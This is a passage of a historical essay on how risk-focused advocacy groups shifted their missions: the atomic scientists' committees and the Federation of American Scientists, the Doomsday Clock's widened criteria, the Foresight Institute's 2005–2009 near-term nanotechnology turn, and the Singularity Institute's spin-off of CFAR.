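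The Federation made a respectable request to Congress, but it also frightened the public, so the evidence that it deliberately left the frightening message to Einstein is weak. The Federation of American Scientists describes its early work as pursuing two goals at once, atomic legislation and public education. It put together *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays published in early 1946, in which Einstein wrote that only "a supranational organization" could prevent war. According to PeaceVoice's *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, the book sold more than 100,000 copies.

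The Emergency Committee had little chance to help or embarrass the lobby, because it existed for only about ten weeks before Truman signed the Act. It became a legal corporation on 6 August 1946, five days after he signed, and its million-dollar campaign began three months later.

The Federation won its law in the same months that it published warnings of annihilation under its own name. This counts against the argument that a group must hide its fear of catastrophe to be trusted on ordinary legislation. The evidence is limited, though, because readers in 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima. A group that warns of danger from machines nobody has yet built asks its audience to believe much more.

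### Shared people and shared money

The bodies were formally separate, but several of them shared members. The physicist Leo Szilard and the chemists Harold Urey and Thorfin Hogness belonged to the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, which began publishing the *Bulletin* in December 1945. All three were also trustees of the Emergency Committee.

Some of Urey's letters, in a file at UC San Diego Library (1947), show how the arrangement worked. In November 1946 E. E. Minett of the Oak Ridge scientists' association thanked the Committee for letting him present the association's programme and needs at a meeting in New York. He hoped the Committee's campaign would pay for a large expansion of the local associations. The following June Willie Higinbotham, who led the Federation, heard that the Committee might hire a full-time scientist, and recommended Minett for the job.

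The Committee passed donations to the Federation, the *Bulletin* and two educational bodies, one of which was the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education. Einstein's name could raise money for groups that few donors had heard of, but those groups had to wait for the Committee's decisions. In December 1947 Oliver Johnson, who ran the Association's correspondence with foreign scientists from Berkeley, learned that money was short. His group had expected six months of secure funding and had planned to print letters from abroad and send films to foreign societies. He asked whether the Committee intended another large appeal, because if not, his group would start its own. Although he had a separate committee with its own letterhead, he could not plan the next half-year until Einstein's trustees replied.

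American tax law, which already limited lobbying by charities, may have encouraged the split between lobby and fund. The Emergency Committee's purposes resembled a charity's. Its certificate of incorporation, held by Oregon State University, begins with the beneficial use of atomic energy and the spread of knowledge about it. Donors also cared about its tax position. When a woman in San Francisco asked about contributions in October 1949, Urey's secretary sent her a December 1946 letter from the tax authorities about the Committee's status. This evidence fits a plan to keep tax-favoured gifts away from lobbying, but it doesn't prove that the founders had one.

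The *Bulletin* was preparing to become independent of the Committee three years before the Committee closed. In August 1948 Hyman Goldsmith, one of the magazine's editors, wrote to Harrison Brown, the Committee's executive vice-chairman, about a plan to find it new sponsors. Goldsmith wanted the record to show that the *Bulletin* was responsible for forming a broad group of scientists, including some of the Committee's trustees, "to replace" the Committee as sponsor.

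### Why the Emergency Committee closed

*Einstein Signs a Proclamation for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists* (2010), an exhibition text from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, attributes the committee's closure to the escalation of the Cold War. That explanation is correct but incomplete. Once the talks at the United Nations had failed, donors had no prospective treaty to support, and the American public had less patience with people who wanted to share control of the bomb with the Soviet Union.

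Suspicion of communism also affected the scientists' own organisations. In the summer of 1946 the executive committee of the other educational body, the National Committee for Atomic Information, dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. Drueding concludes from FBI documents that the committee wanted to remove any possible communist influence, although it denied this. From 1947 scientists with left-wing connections had trouble getting the security clearances that their jobs required. The physicist Edward Condon, an early leader of the movement, faced hearings before the House Committee on Un-American Activities. Memos within the movement then told scientists to separate their political opinions from established facts, which would have been hard for an organisation that presented the abolition of war as the conclusion of six facts.

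The Committee also struggled to find money and volunteers. Its professional fundraiser, Harold Oram, warned in his contract (copy at UC San Diego Library) that success would depend on the scientists' willingness to speak at meetings and help write the appeals. Harry Hanszen of Houston took from early February to late March 1947 to tell Urey that he was too busy to organise a local group. When a physicist proposed in 1948 that the Committee pay for a permanent group to study atomic policy, Urey replied that it couldn't, and doubted that any private body could keep paying for one.

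By the end of 1948 the trustees had concluded that educating the public about atomic energy was a long task that "cannot be solved on an emergency basis". Eight busy scientists could lend their names to an appeal for a year or two, but their committee could not sustain a national education programme.

The trustees disagreed about how to use the remaining money. Einstein wrote to Brown in June 1951 that the *Bulletin* had once served the Committee's purpose but was now "no more than a publication of neutral information". He and Szilard wanted the money to go to the Quakers, whom Einstein admired for their long loyalty to humanity above nations. The other trustees did not agree. The trustees met at Einstein's home in September 1951 to dissolve the Committee, and it formally ceased to exist on 10 October. The American Institute of Physics' *Einstein was suspected of disloyalty and publicly opposed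 McCarthyism* names the Federation as the Committee's successor, but the money went to the *Bulletin*.

Einstein was in effect accusing the *Bulletin* of mission drift, and by his own standards he was right, since a magazine that prints several sides of a debate no longer campaigns for one of them. Yet neutrality probably helped the *Bulletin* outlive its sponsor at a time when Congress was investigating scientists for their politics. Einstein's own cause, world government, had lost its best-known scientific backer. Several trustees continued to oppose nuclear war elsewhere, including at the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met.

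### The Federation's wider agenda

The Federation of Atomic Scientists broadened early. In early 1946 it replaced "Atomic" with "American" in its name to attract a wider range of supporters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948. In the 1950s it spent much effort defending scientists whose loyalty the government doubted, and Alice Kimball Smith credits it for this work in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), her history of the movement. By 1961 the Federation's role was less obvious than it had been in November 1945, and it was using its newsletter to invite members to tell a Long Range Goals Committee what that role should be.

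The encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists* reports that the group opened a permanent Washington headquarters in 1974, its first since the late 1940s, and that by the mid-1980s it relied more on journalists and policy analysts than on famous scientists. Today it sorts its work under headings that include emerging technology, climate, government capacity and "Global Risk". It has held a congressional briefing on wildfires, which cost the country up to an estimated $424 billion a year, according to its *AI Didn’t Invent Existential Risk*.

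Some of this is in line with the founders' wishes. Besides international control and the peaceful use of atomic energy, they wanted to promote science and protect the freedom of scientists, so a member from 1945 would recognise much of the general science policy. The nuclear work has certainly been diluted, from nearly the whole agenda to part of one heading among several. But it continues, and the Scoville Fellowship's *Federation of American Scientists*, a page for young people seeking placements in the field, calls the assessments of the federation's Nuclear Information Project the "gold standard".

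International control, the first aim the founders listed, is a clearer example of drift. The Federation of American Scientists now publishes a vision of a "healthy, safe, prosperous and equitable society", which almost any public body could adopt. The drift was gradual and open, and it followed the failure of the original aim at the United Nations. If the federation had campaigned only for international control after 1950, it might have kept to its mission but lost its members.

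### The Doomsday Clock since 2007

The *Bulletin* introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947 as a drawing of a clock face on which midnight stood for catastrophe. The danger of nuclear war dominated it for sixty years. In January 2007 the *Bulletin* moved the hand from seven minutes before midnight to five and for the first time counted climate change among its reasons. It has since added dangers from biology, AI and organised disinformation.

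The Clock now stands at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists, decides the setting each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), published on 27 January. For the 2026 setting, the Board mainly blamed the great powers, which had become more aggressive and nationalistic while cooperation between them collapsed. It also cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of New START (the last major treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons), record levels of carbon dioxide, and the spread of AI in armed forces. The biological dangers it listed included "mirror life", artificial cells built from mirror-image molecules, which might escape the natural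 controls on ordinary microbes and kill on a vast scale. The next setting is due in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker object that the Clock does not measure anything definite. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he noted that the hand stood further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007, partly because the editors had added climate change by then. The small steps of recent years make the problem more obvious. According to CBS News' *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight*, the Board set the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight in 2023, kept it there in 2024 and moved it to 89 in 2025. Readers could not work out why the 2025 change was one second rather than five.

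Adding dangers together also hides information. If two nuclear powers signed a good treaty in the same year that scientists found the climate warming faster than expected, the Board might judge that the two cancel out and leave the hand where it is. Someone who looked only at the Clock would miss both. When the Clock followed mainly nuclear danger, a reader could at least connect a movement with a particular kind of event. In 1991, for example, the Board moved the hand back to 17 minutes to midnight after the Cold War ended and the superpowers signed an arms treaty.

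The *Bulletin* replies that the Clock was never an instrument of that kind. Its president, Alexandra Bell, called the Clock "a tool for communicating" when she explained the 2026 setting (Rogers, *Doomsday Clock 2026*, 2026). The *Bulletin* chooses dangers that come from human technology, and it believes that people can control what they have created. The Board also argues that the dangers make each other worse, since disinformation spread by AI makes it harder for a country to discuss nuclear war or climate change sensibly. The *Bulletin* publishes longer statements on each danger separately, such as *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

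This is a good defence of using a clock face to get attention, but a poor one of announcing that the world is closer to catastrophe than ever. That announcement compares 2026 with years when the Board's predecessors were counting different dangers. The comparison means little if the Clock is only a way of communicating. If the *Bulletin* means the comparison seriously, it should explain to its readers how it weighs ocean warming against the expiry of a treaty.

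Adding climate change was still a reasoned response to a new danger rather than drift. By 2007 the evidence of human-caused warming was strong, and warming fits the *Bulletin*'s concern with what people do with their own technology. But adding it diluted the nuclear warning. The 2026 statement also mixes threats to all of humanity with harms that are terrible but not existential, such as more than 60,000 heat-related deaths in Europe in a year and the decline of American public health agencies. At the announcement the Board's chair, Daniel Holz, even connected two fatal shootings by federal agents in Minnesota to governments escaping accountability, which the Board believes makes every other danger harder to control. The connection may be real, but every addition of this kind makes it harder to say what would move the Clock's hand back.

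## The Foresight Institute's turn to near-term nanotechnology, 2005 to 2009

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare people for a technology that nobody had yet built, whereas the atomic scientists had warned of a weapon that already existed. Drexler expected the technology to bring great wealth and possibly terrible weapons. The institute talked mainly about that distant future until 2005, when it put clean energy, clean water and medicine at the centre of its work. Less than four years later it changed course again.

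### What molecular manufacturing would do

Molecular manufacturing, also known as atomically precise manufacturing, would use programmable machines to build products by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Living cells already do something similar when they link small molecules in a set order to make proteins. Factories, by contrast, normally cut, melt or mix matter in bulk. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described tiny "assemblers" that could make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

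Much of the promise and the danger comes from factories that could copy themselves. Chris Phoenix, who co-founded a centre to study the dangers, gave an example in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). If a factory could copy itself in a day, and each copy did the same, there would be about a billion after thirty days. Phoenix thought such factories could produce cheap solar cells and machines that remove carbon from the air. Anyone with a desktop model and enough raw material could make what they needed, which might save people who now die because they lack a technology.

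The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Phoenix feared that a country with a lead could multiply new weapons so quickly that no rival could catch up. Rivals who saw this coming might join an arms race or attack first. He doubted that nuclear-style deterrence would prevent war, because the weapons would be too varied and change too fast for either side to calculate the result. Nanobot's *National Nanotechnology 'Disarmament' Initiative* (2004) quotes Drexler, who expected a military revolution "greater than the transition from hand-made spears to mass-produced guns".

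The public heard more about "grey goo", runaway machines that would turn some or all of the living world into copies of themselves. Drexler had warned of it in 1986 and came to regret the attention it received. In June 2004 he and Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that nobody needed to build free-roaming replicators, because a fixed machine "no more mobile than a desktop printer" would do the work better. According to the Foresight Institute's *new beginnings in nanotechnology policy*, a reprint from *The New Atlantis*, the two hoped to move the discussion to weapons, economic disruption and political abuse. Of these, only a war fought with such weapons looks like a plausible existential risk. In 2014 Phoenix still thought that someone would probably try to make grey goo one day.

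### How "nanotechnology" changed its meaning

Drexler's readers used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular manufacturing, while chemists and materials scientists used it for work on anything a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, such as very fine powders or carbon tubes. The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* calls this a "strange dual meaning". Government funding then determined which meaning most people would use.

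In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a federal research programme. The historian Patrick McCray writes that dozens of universities and companies then started nanoscale programmes, and that California began building a $55 million laboratory in Santa Barbara in 2003. Open Philanthropy reads the NNI's definition of nanotechnology as broad enough to include molecular manufacturing, which was Drexler's programme, as well as carbon nanotubes and the microscopes that can image single atoms. However, the money went to work other than Drexler's.

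In *Exploring Nanotechnology's Origins, Institutions, and Communities*, McCray, Mody and colleagues (2016) explain how the ordinary meaning of nanotechnology prevailed. They found that the new centres followed older models from materials science and electronics, and that nanotechnology had produced little knowledge that those fields would not have produced anyway. Existing laboratories could take the new name, and the money that came with it, without changing much of what they did. Drexler had no comparable network of laboratories. McCray's *The Visioneers* (2013) describes him as one of a group of engineers who made detailed designs for a radically different future and promoted them to the public. They attracted many believers but had to defend their credibility against people who thought the designs were fantasies.

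Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, writes that the NNI largely excluded Drexler and set his ideas aside in favour of more feasible work. He says the programme began under President George W. Bush in 2003, but it already existed when Bush signed a law strengthening it that year.

Many scientists thought molecular manufacturing would not work. The best known was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a family of carbon molecules. He argued that mechanical "fingers" would be too thick to handle single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes work without them. If Smalley was right, that was reason enough for the NNI to leave out Drexler's programme.

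Phoenix gave GiveWell a second reason. He said that leaders of the NNI and of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, opposed molecular manufacturing because they feared that its perceived risks would make policymakers cut funding for all nanotechnology. On his account, they were acting on the credibility argument from the mainstream side, protecting respectable work by distancing it from a frightening idea. But Phoenix was not a neutral witness. He also said that scientists in his field began to face career limits in the mid-1990s, several years before the NNI existed, so worry about its budget cannot be the whole explanation.

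There was certainly personal hostility. The alliance's founding president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked "Drexlerians" in public, and resigned in May 2004 after his remarks irritated some of the companies he represented. Nanobot also reported, citing one unnamed source, that an NNI official had tried and failed to withdraw Drexler's invitation to a university conference.

Drexler and his institute were just as combative. MIT Technology Review describes a Foresight conference that attracted about 300 people, more than 120 of them from academic or government laboratories. Drexler used his lunchtime speech to attack his critics. The Foresight Institute accused the country's senior nanotechnology leaders of being "in denial" and complained of official disinformation. Drexler, writing as its chairman, was milder about short-term research. He called it "well worth doing" as long as it did not starve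 the work on molecular machines, which he believed it was already doing.

### Muehlhauser's comparison with other young fields

Muehlhauser wrote his case studies for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how donors could help a small field grow. He chose several of the fields because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in 2016. Two of them, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), had grown very slowly.

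Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both fields had gone to the public before doing much technical work, and had spoken dismissively of the scientists whose work was closest to theirs. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly believed that it had brought in large sums. They then worked to keep the advocates out of their profession. Muehlhauser stresses that he is very uncertain whether any of this slowed the fields' growth, because doubts about feasibility could explain the slow growth by themselves.

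Bioethics, which he studied most closely, is a useful contrast. Foundations and other early funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and the new bioethicists soon replaced doctors as the recognised authorities on medical ethics. They succeeded largely because doctors had neglected the subject. Drexler's followers had no such opening, because chemists were already studying chemistry. If Muehlhauser's suspicion is right, Foresight's reputation suffered partly because of how its people treated scientists in neighbouring fields, and changing its focus would not have repaired that damage.

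### The announcement of May 2005

Scott Mize, a software engineer who had co-founded a company making measuring instruments for nanotechnology, became Foresight's president in August 2004. That year he told *The New Atlantis* that he wanted to make the institute more relevant to current issues and to show how nanotechnology could help with global warming, water supplies and pandemics.

On 23 May 2005 he announced the change. The institute took the name Foresight Nanotech Institute to make its focus clear to newcomers. Foresight Nanotech Institute (2005) said that the institute had largely succeeded in its first mission of educating people about nanotechnology's potential. Its new mission was to ensure that the world put nanotechnology to beneficial use.

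It then set out six "Nanotechnology Challenges" on which it thought research money would do the most good:

1. clean energy for the whole world
2. abundant clean water
3. better health and longer lives
4. more productive farming
5. powerful information technology everywhere
6. the development of space

Mize said Foresight had so far concentrated on the long-term potential of the technology "while carefully identifying the risks". It would continue that work but "concentrate more on near- and medium-term applications". He expected the new focus to bring alliances with a wider range of groups.

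Mize kept both kinds of work in one legal entity and changed the proportions. In the terms used here, he announced a dilution of the long-term work and promised that there would be no drift. He was open about this, and any member who read the press release could see it.

The promise was less specific about danger than about potential. All six challenges concerned benefits, and none dealt with the weapons that worried Phoenix, or even with the industrial accidents that ordinary nanomaterials might cause. The institute said it would keep educating people about "benefits and risks", and in January 2008 it still listed guidelines for research and development among its activities. But a new donor who read the challenges would have taken it for a group that promoted useful inventions.

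### Mize's reasons

In September 2005, Mize told David Forman of the trade magazine *Small Times* that Foresight had done its job of introducing the idea and now needed a place in the field that had grown up around it (Forman 2005). Clean energy was the easiest cause to explain because it led directly to fuel cells, solar cells and hydrogen storage, which governments and companies might already pay for.

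Mize also wanted to distance the institute from its past. Foresight had begun to say "productive nanosystems" instead of "molecular nanotechnology", and Mize said the new term was meant to "wipe the slate clean" of old connotations. When Forman asked whether the old idea was part of the new one, Mize said only that some of the ideas were related. His answer did not exclude scientists who disliked Drexler's proposals, but readers could not tell from it whether Foresight still believed in those proposals.

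The third reason was Drexler himself. Mize said that the institute had existed in its early days to spread "the ideas of one person or a small group of people", but was now "a much bigger tent". Drexler and the other pioneers were honoured and welcome, alongside people with different views of how the technology would develop. This was a sensible response to the quarrels of the previous years, and it fits Muehlhauser's diagnosis better than the six challenges do.

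Mize applied the same thinking to prizes. Foresight had offered the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize to the first people to make certain nanoscale devices. Nobody had won it, and he thought one of its faults was that the goal lay too far in the future. He was working with the X-Prize Foundation, whose $10 million award had encouraged private space flight, to find goals reachable in a reasonable time.

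Forman asked Mize whether nanotechnology was the right tool, and why Foresight didn't also support other solutions if it cared about clean energy. Mize replied that the institute's charter confined it to nanotechnology. The six challenges therefore moved Foresight closer to mainstream issues without making it cause-neutral, and it had a weaker claim to those issues than organisations founded to solve them. A donor who cared mainly about clean water, for example, could have found groups free to choose whichever method worked best.

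Another of Muehlhauser's cases shows donors moving the opposite way. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz advised the funders of conservative lawyers in America to give up quick, easily measured activities that achieved little, such as filing briefs in other people's cases, and invest in a long intellectual struggle. Many foundations followed the advice, and the movement did much better afterwards. The case shows that a small movement can gain influence without turning to short-term results. It doesn't prove that Mize chose wrongly, because the conservative lawyers had wealthy supporters and an established profession to work in, and Foresight had neither.

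### The roadmap as a bridge

Mize answered fears for the long-term work by pointing to the Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems, which he described as an effort "to connect the dots between the near term and longer term". Productive nanosystems are molecular-scale systems that make other useful materials and devices. He told Forman that nanotechnology would pass from passive materials to active ones, such as particles that deliver a drug, then to devices, and finally to systems that could build things. The roadmap would identify the steps, and was modelled on the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which that industry used to coordinate the many groups whose tools were needed for each new generation of chips.

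Foresight and Battelle, a large nonprofit research organisation that manages US national laboratories, launched the roadmap project in June 2005 with $250,000 from the Waitt Family Foundation. *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* lists the NanoBusiness Alliance, by then under new leadership, among the industry groups that endorsed the project. This is some evidence that Foresight had broadened its support, since the alliance's former president had ridiculed Drexler's followers only a year or so earlier. *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* (Peterson, 2008), which was sent to members, no longer includes the alliance in its list of supporting organisations, though that list may be incomplete.

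Three national laboratories hosted workshops for the roadmap, and more than 70 people contributed. They finished it in December 2007, a year late, and Foresight and Battelle officially presented it on 29 January 2008. The roadmap was 198 pages long and came with 210 pages of working papers.

Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) describes two main ways to build with atomic precision. One uses the fine tip of a scanning probe microscope to move or remove atoms on a surface. The other uses molecules such as DNA and proteins, which chemists can design to fold and join by themselves. The roadmap recommends developing sharper and more consistent tips, controls accurate to less than a tenth of a nanometre, design software, and catalogues of molecular parts. It also proposes combining the two approaches, for example by attaching engineered proteins to large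 DNA frameworks.

The link between near-term nanotechnology and molecular machines was partly commercial. Sensors, catalysts, computer parts and drugs can be valuable in tiny amounts, so companies might sell them while the methods were still slow and expensive. The income would help pay for better tools, which would make more complicated products. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports combining two tasks when work on one makes the other easier for the same worker. The plan came close to meeting that condition, because a chemist who learned to make a better sensor would also be learning to build molecular machines.

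But while selling early products and developing molecular manufacturing helped each other, preventing its misuse was a third task, and the roadmap's call to action lists only clean energy and medicine as goals for the United States. If Phoenix was right about the weapons, faster progress might have brought the danger sooner. On the other hand, a public roadmap might encourage open, gradual development, which by 2014 Phoenix had come to think would be safer than a secret government project. The roadmap recommends international cooperation to deliver the benefits sooner and avoid duplicated work, rather than for safety.

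Paul Burrows, a scientist at one of the laboratories that hosted the workshops, wrote the most useful early assessment. Burrows (2007) said that the project tried to close a "vision gap" between what Drexler had promised and what laboratories could do. He warned that the nanotechnology roadmap was much more speculative than the semiconductor roadmap, which had served an existing industry. He thought it was valuable because a researcher working on one part could be more confident that others would invent the rest. Burrows had supplied material for the roadmap, so his praise was not entirely independent. Another participant, in Somewhereville's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), said the roadmap was as much a snapshot of current research and very short-term routes as a plan for the future.

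Drexler remained at the centre of the project. He sat on the steering committee, was one of three people on the technical leadership team and one of five editors, and was chief technical adviser to Nanorex, a company that directly supported the project. Drexler (2007), in *Nanotechnology roadmap published*, credited Battelle with leading the work, though Burrows credited Foresight. The project brought in many scientists from outside Drexler's circle, and its name and partners were more respectable, but it was still a plan for reaching the goal he had set in 1986.

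There is little evidence of an effect on funding. Phoenix estimated in 2014 that the world was spending about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, unless some government was working in secret. The US Department of Energy held a workshop on the subject in 2015, which shows some official interest, but it came seven years after the roadmap and may have had other causes.

### The return to the old name

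On 11 February 2009 Foresight appointed J. Storrs Hall as president. Hall was a computer scientist who had written about nanotechnology and machine ethics. Mize no longer held the post, and Peterson, who had also served as president, stayed on as vice-president.

The institute's formal return to its old name is usually dated to June 2009, but the change was visible four months earlier. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009) had already dropped "Nanotech" from the name and gave a wider mission of promoting the benefits and helping avoid the dangers of "nanotechnology, AI, biotech, and similar life-changing developments". The mission statement now mentioned dangers again, whereas the 2005 version had covered only beneficial use, and the six challenges did not appear.

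Foresight seems never to have published a reason for giving up the name. Peterson said that Hall's expertise would let the institute cover more technologies and show how they affected one another. In a year-end letter to members, *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, Hall predicted that nanotechnology and AI would begin to have major effects outside the laboratory within a decade or two, and described them as the kind of technology Foresight was founded to watch. These remarks explain why the institute wanted a wider subject, but they don't show that it considered the near-term programme a failure.

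Other explanations are possible. Mize, who had designed the programme, was no longer in charge, and the roadmap, its largest project, was complete. Money may also have mattered, since Hall's letter asked members to help raise $30,000 for a challenge grant. All of this is guesswork. The near-term identity lasted less than four years, and the interest in transformative technology came before it and continued after it.

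### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Phoenix and Mike Treder, a former business manager, had chosen a narrower focus when they founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in New York in December 2002. The centre studied what molecular manufacturing might do and how governments could control it. Treder was as hopeful as Drexler about the benefits, but he gave the dangers equal prominence and said that "the human race can't afford to do this wrong". The centre was an affiliate of World Care, an international charity, and described its role as mainly educational.

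The centre was separate from Foresight, but the two shared ideas and some people. Phoenix wrote the 2004 paper on grey goo with Drexler, and a participant in the roadmap project published a summary of its launch on the centre's website. The two organisations might have divided the work well, with Foresight seeking partners among energy companies and national laboratories while the centre spoke plainly about weapons. There is no sign that anyone planned this, and the centre was already more than two years old when Foresight changed its name.

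The centre seems to have faded. Phoenix was still its director of research in 2014, when he told GiveWell that he knew of no promising way to reduce the scepticism or the career risks that kept scientists out of the field. He said a donor could start by paying a group of experts to check his analysis, which suggests that few people had checked it in the centre's first twelve years. A copy of the centre's website from June 2020 survives, but it does not show that anyone still worked there, and there is no clear record of whether or when the centre closed.

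Foresight's ability to move on to AI and biotechnology probably helped it survive more than the six challenges did. The centre depended on public interest in a single technology, which declined when that technology failed to arrive. Foresight was also sixteen years older than the centre, had members who funded it, and ran well-known conferences and prizes. Given these differences, its survival is not enough to show that combining mainstream advocacy with work on existential risk kept it going.

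### Foresight since 2009

The institute never went back to near-term nanotechnology as its main identity. WordDisk's *The Foresight Institute*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry from 2024, describes a research nonprofit in San Francisco that works on nanotechnology, safe artificial general intelligence, biotechnology and longevity. It still has a programme on molecular machines, and another on using computer science to help people cooperate. An editor on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, also noticed the change, remarking that Foresight now seemed to hold many online events on subjects such as existential risk.

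## The Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality

The Foresight Institute changed its emphasis within a single organisation. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose staff feared that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, instead created a second organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), with an aim that few people would find strange. CFAR ran workshops on clear thinking and better decisions. It had its own name and charitable status, and it welcomed people who had no interest in AI. In December 2016, about four years after the launch, its leaders announced that CFAR's aim was AI safety.

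### Why an AI institute taught clear thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines quickly surpass human intelligence. From 2008, though, he put much of his energy into LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well. A supporter of the institute gave this account in early 2013 in *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of the groups that had formed around the term "singularity".

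The main purpose was recruitment. A commenter who had read the institute's board minutes explained that it had not found enough people "capable of thinking about the future in non-crazy ways" through its writing on high technology. Yudkowsky therefore gathered a community around good thinking, and the institute then went back to promoting its concerns about AI. The journalist Jennifer Kahn gave a similar explanation in the *New York Times* in 2016, quoted in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to work out how to overcome that.

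The supporter who wrote the history had doubted that the institute needed this detour into rationality work, because he had found its website in 2005 and joined in without any training. He conceded in the comments that the work had done "a much better job of bringing in good people". This was only his impression, and nobody in the discussion tried to estimate how many of those people would have come anyway.

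The institute was small for an organisation with two programmes and a conference. In notes from February 2011, Open Philanthropy (2011) recorded spending of about $500,000 a year and income of $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. At that size, the overheads of a second organisation would be noticeable.

### The plan of 2011 and the launch of CFAR

In the summer of 2011 the institute ran a week-long "minicamp" on rationality, followed by a longer "boot camp". On 26 August it announced its first strategic plan. The notice, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), presents the plan as part of an effort to be more open with supporters. Luke Muehlhauser, whose later study of young research fields is relevant to the Foresight case, was an intern at the time. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said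 he had spent over a hundred hours working on the plan with everyone in the organisation, and that the board had ratified it.

In the plan, the Singularity Institute listed three opportunities. It could become more transparent, build ties with people interested in critical thinking, humanism and "optimal philanthropy", and "spin off rationality training to another organization" in order to concentrate on Friendly AI research. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a machine whose goals would be good for people.

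The reason given at the time was therefore focus, with no mention of reputation. Readers who discussed the plan online suggested other reasons. One thought that the institute's donors expected their money to go to AI, and that many sceptics and atheists who liked careful reasoning saw the singularity as a fringe belief. In this reader's view, promoting both from the same organisation would hurt the training more than it helped the belief. Another guessed that rationality courses might one day pay for themselves in every major city, and would then take over the institute's attention if they stayed inside it. These were onlookers' guesses, but the first is very close to the credibility argument.

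The new body was already incorporated when the plan appeared. Rice and Naik date its articles of incorporation to 18 July 2011 and its recognition as a 501(c)(3) charity to 26 July. Its legal name was the Feynman Foundation, though the people involved called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". The institute announced the name CFAR in May 2012, and the foundation adopted it in July. One of the first people to work on it recalled that, in early 2012, it was meant to rely on the institute at first and become independent some months later. This is why some accounts date CFAR's founding to 2011 and others to 2012, while *The Singularity Wars* places the spin-off in late 2012.

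Salamon founded it with Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch. Critch's page about it, *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, describes workshops that drew on cognitive science, especially Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on errors of judgement. He gives the purpose in general terms, asking for instance whether people could do more good if they understood the biases that distort their altruistic decisions. In April 2011 Salamon had invited people to a camp on "Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk", but the three camps she announced in March 2012 were on "Rationality and Awesomeness". Titles are only slight evidence of strategy, but a newcomer who read only the later one would not have expected the camps to discuss extinction.

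### The sale of the Summit and the name

One reader of the 2011 plan asked why the institute was not also spinning off its conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute sold the conference within two years.

The institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had launched the yearly Summit in 2006. The strategic plan called it a growing source of funding and noted that some speakers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, had later produced work important to the institute's mission. But speakers mostly talked about whatever technology interested them rather than that mission, and according to *The Singularity Wars*, they helped the institute mainly by tacitly endorsing it when they appeared. By February 2011 the Summit was only slightly profitable.

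Kurzweil was also the driving force behind Singularity University, which had opened in 2008 to teach and encourage new technology. He used "singularity" for the general acceleration of technical progress, so the two neighbouring organisations meant different things by the word. They settled the matter when Singularity University bought the Summit and the whole "Singularity" brand. By early 2013 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It kept that name when it turned to public warnings in 2024.

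The supporter thought the new name clever. Many people in the software industry had avoided "artificial intelligence" since enthusiasm for the field collapsed around 1990, and "machine intelligence" let the institute drop both that term and "singularity". The drawback he saw was that any AI laboratory could have used the name, including one racing to build the machines MIRI feared. A past donor wrote in the comments that he was delighted by the sale and would probably give more, because he had found it bizarre that the institute gave a stage to people who didn't agree with it.

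The institute had now shed two popular activities. It sold the Summit to a buyer with its own aims and gave up any say in the programme, whereas CFAR went to colleagues. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, later described Muehlhauser's years in charge as a time when "a simple, intelligible structure" replaced chaos at the institute. The new director, the spin-off and the sale came close together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the spin-off.

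### Shared staff, premises and donors

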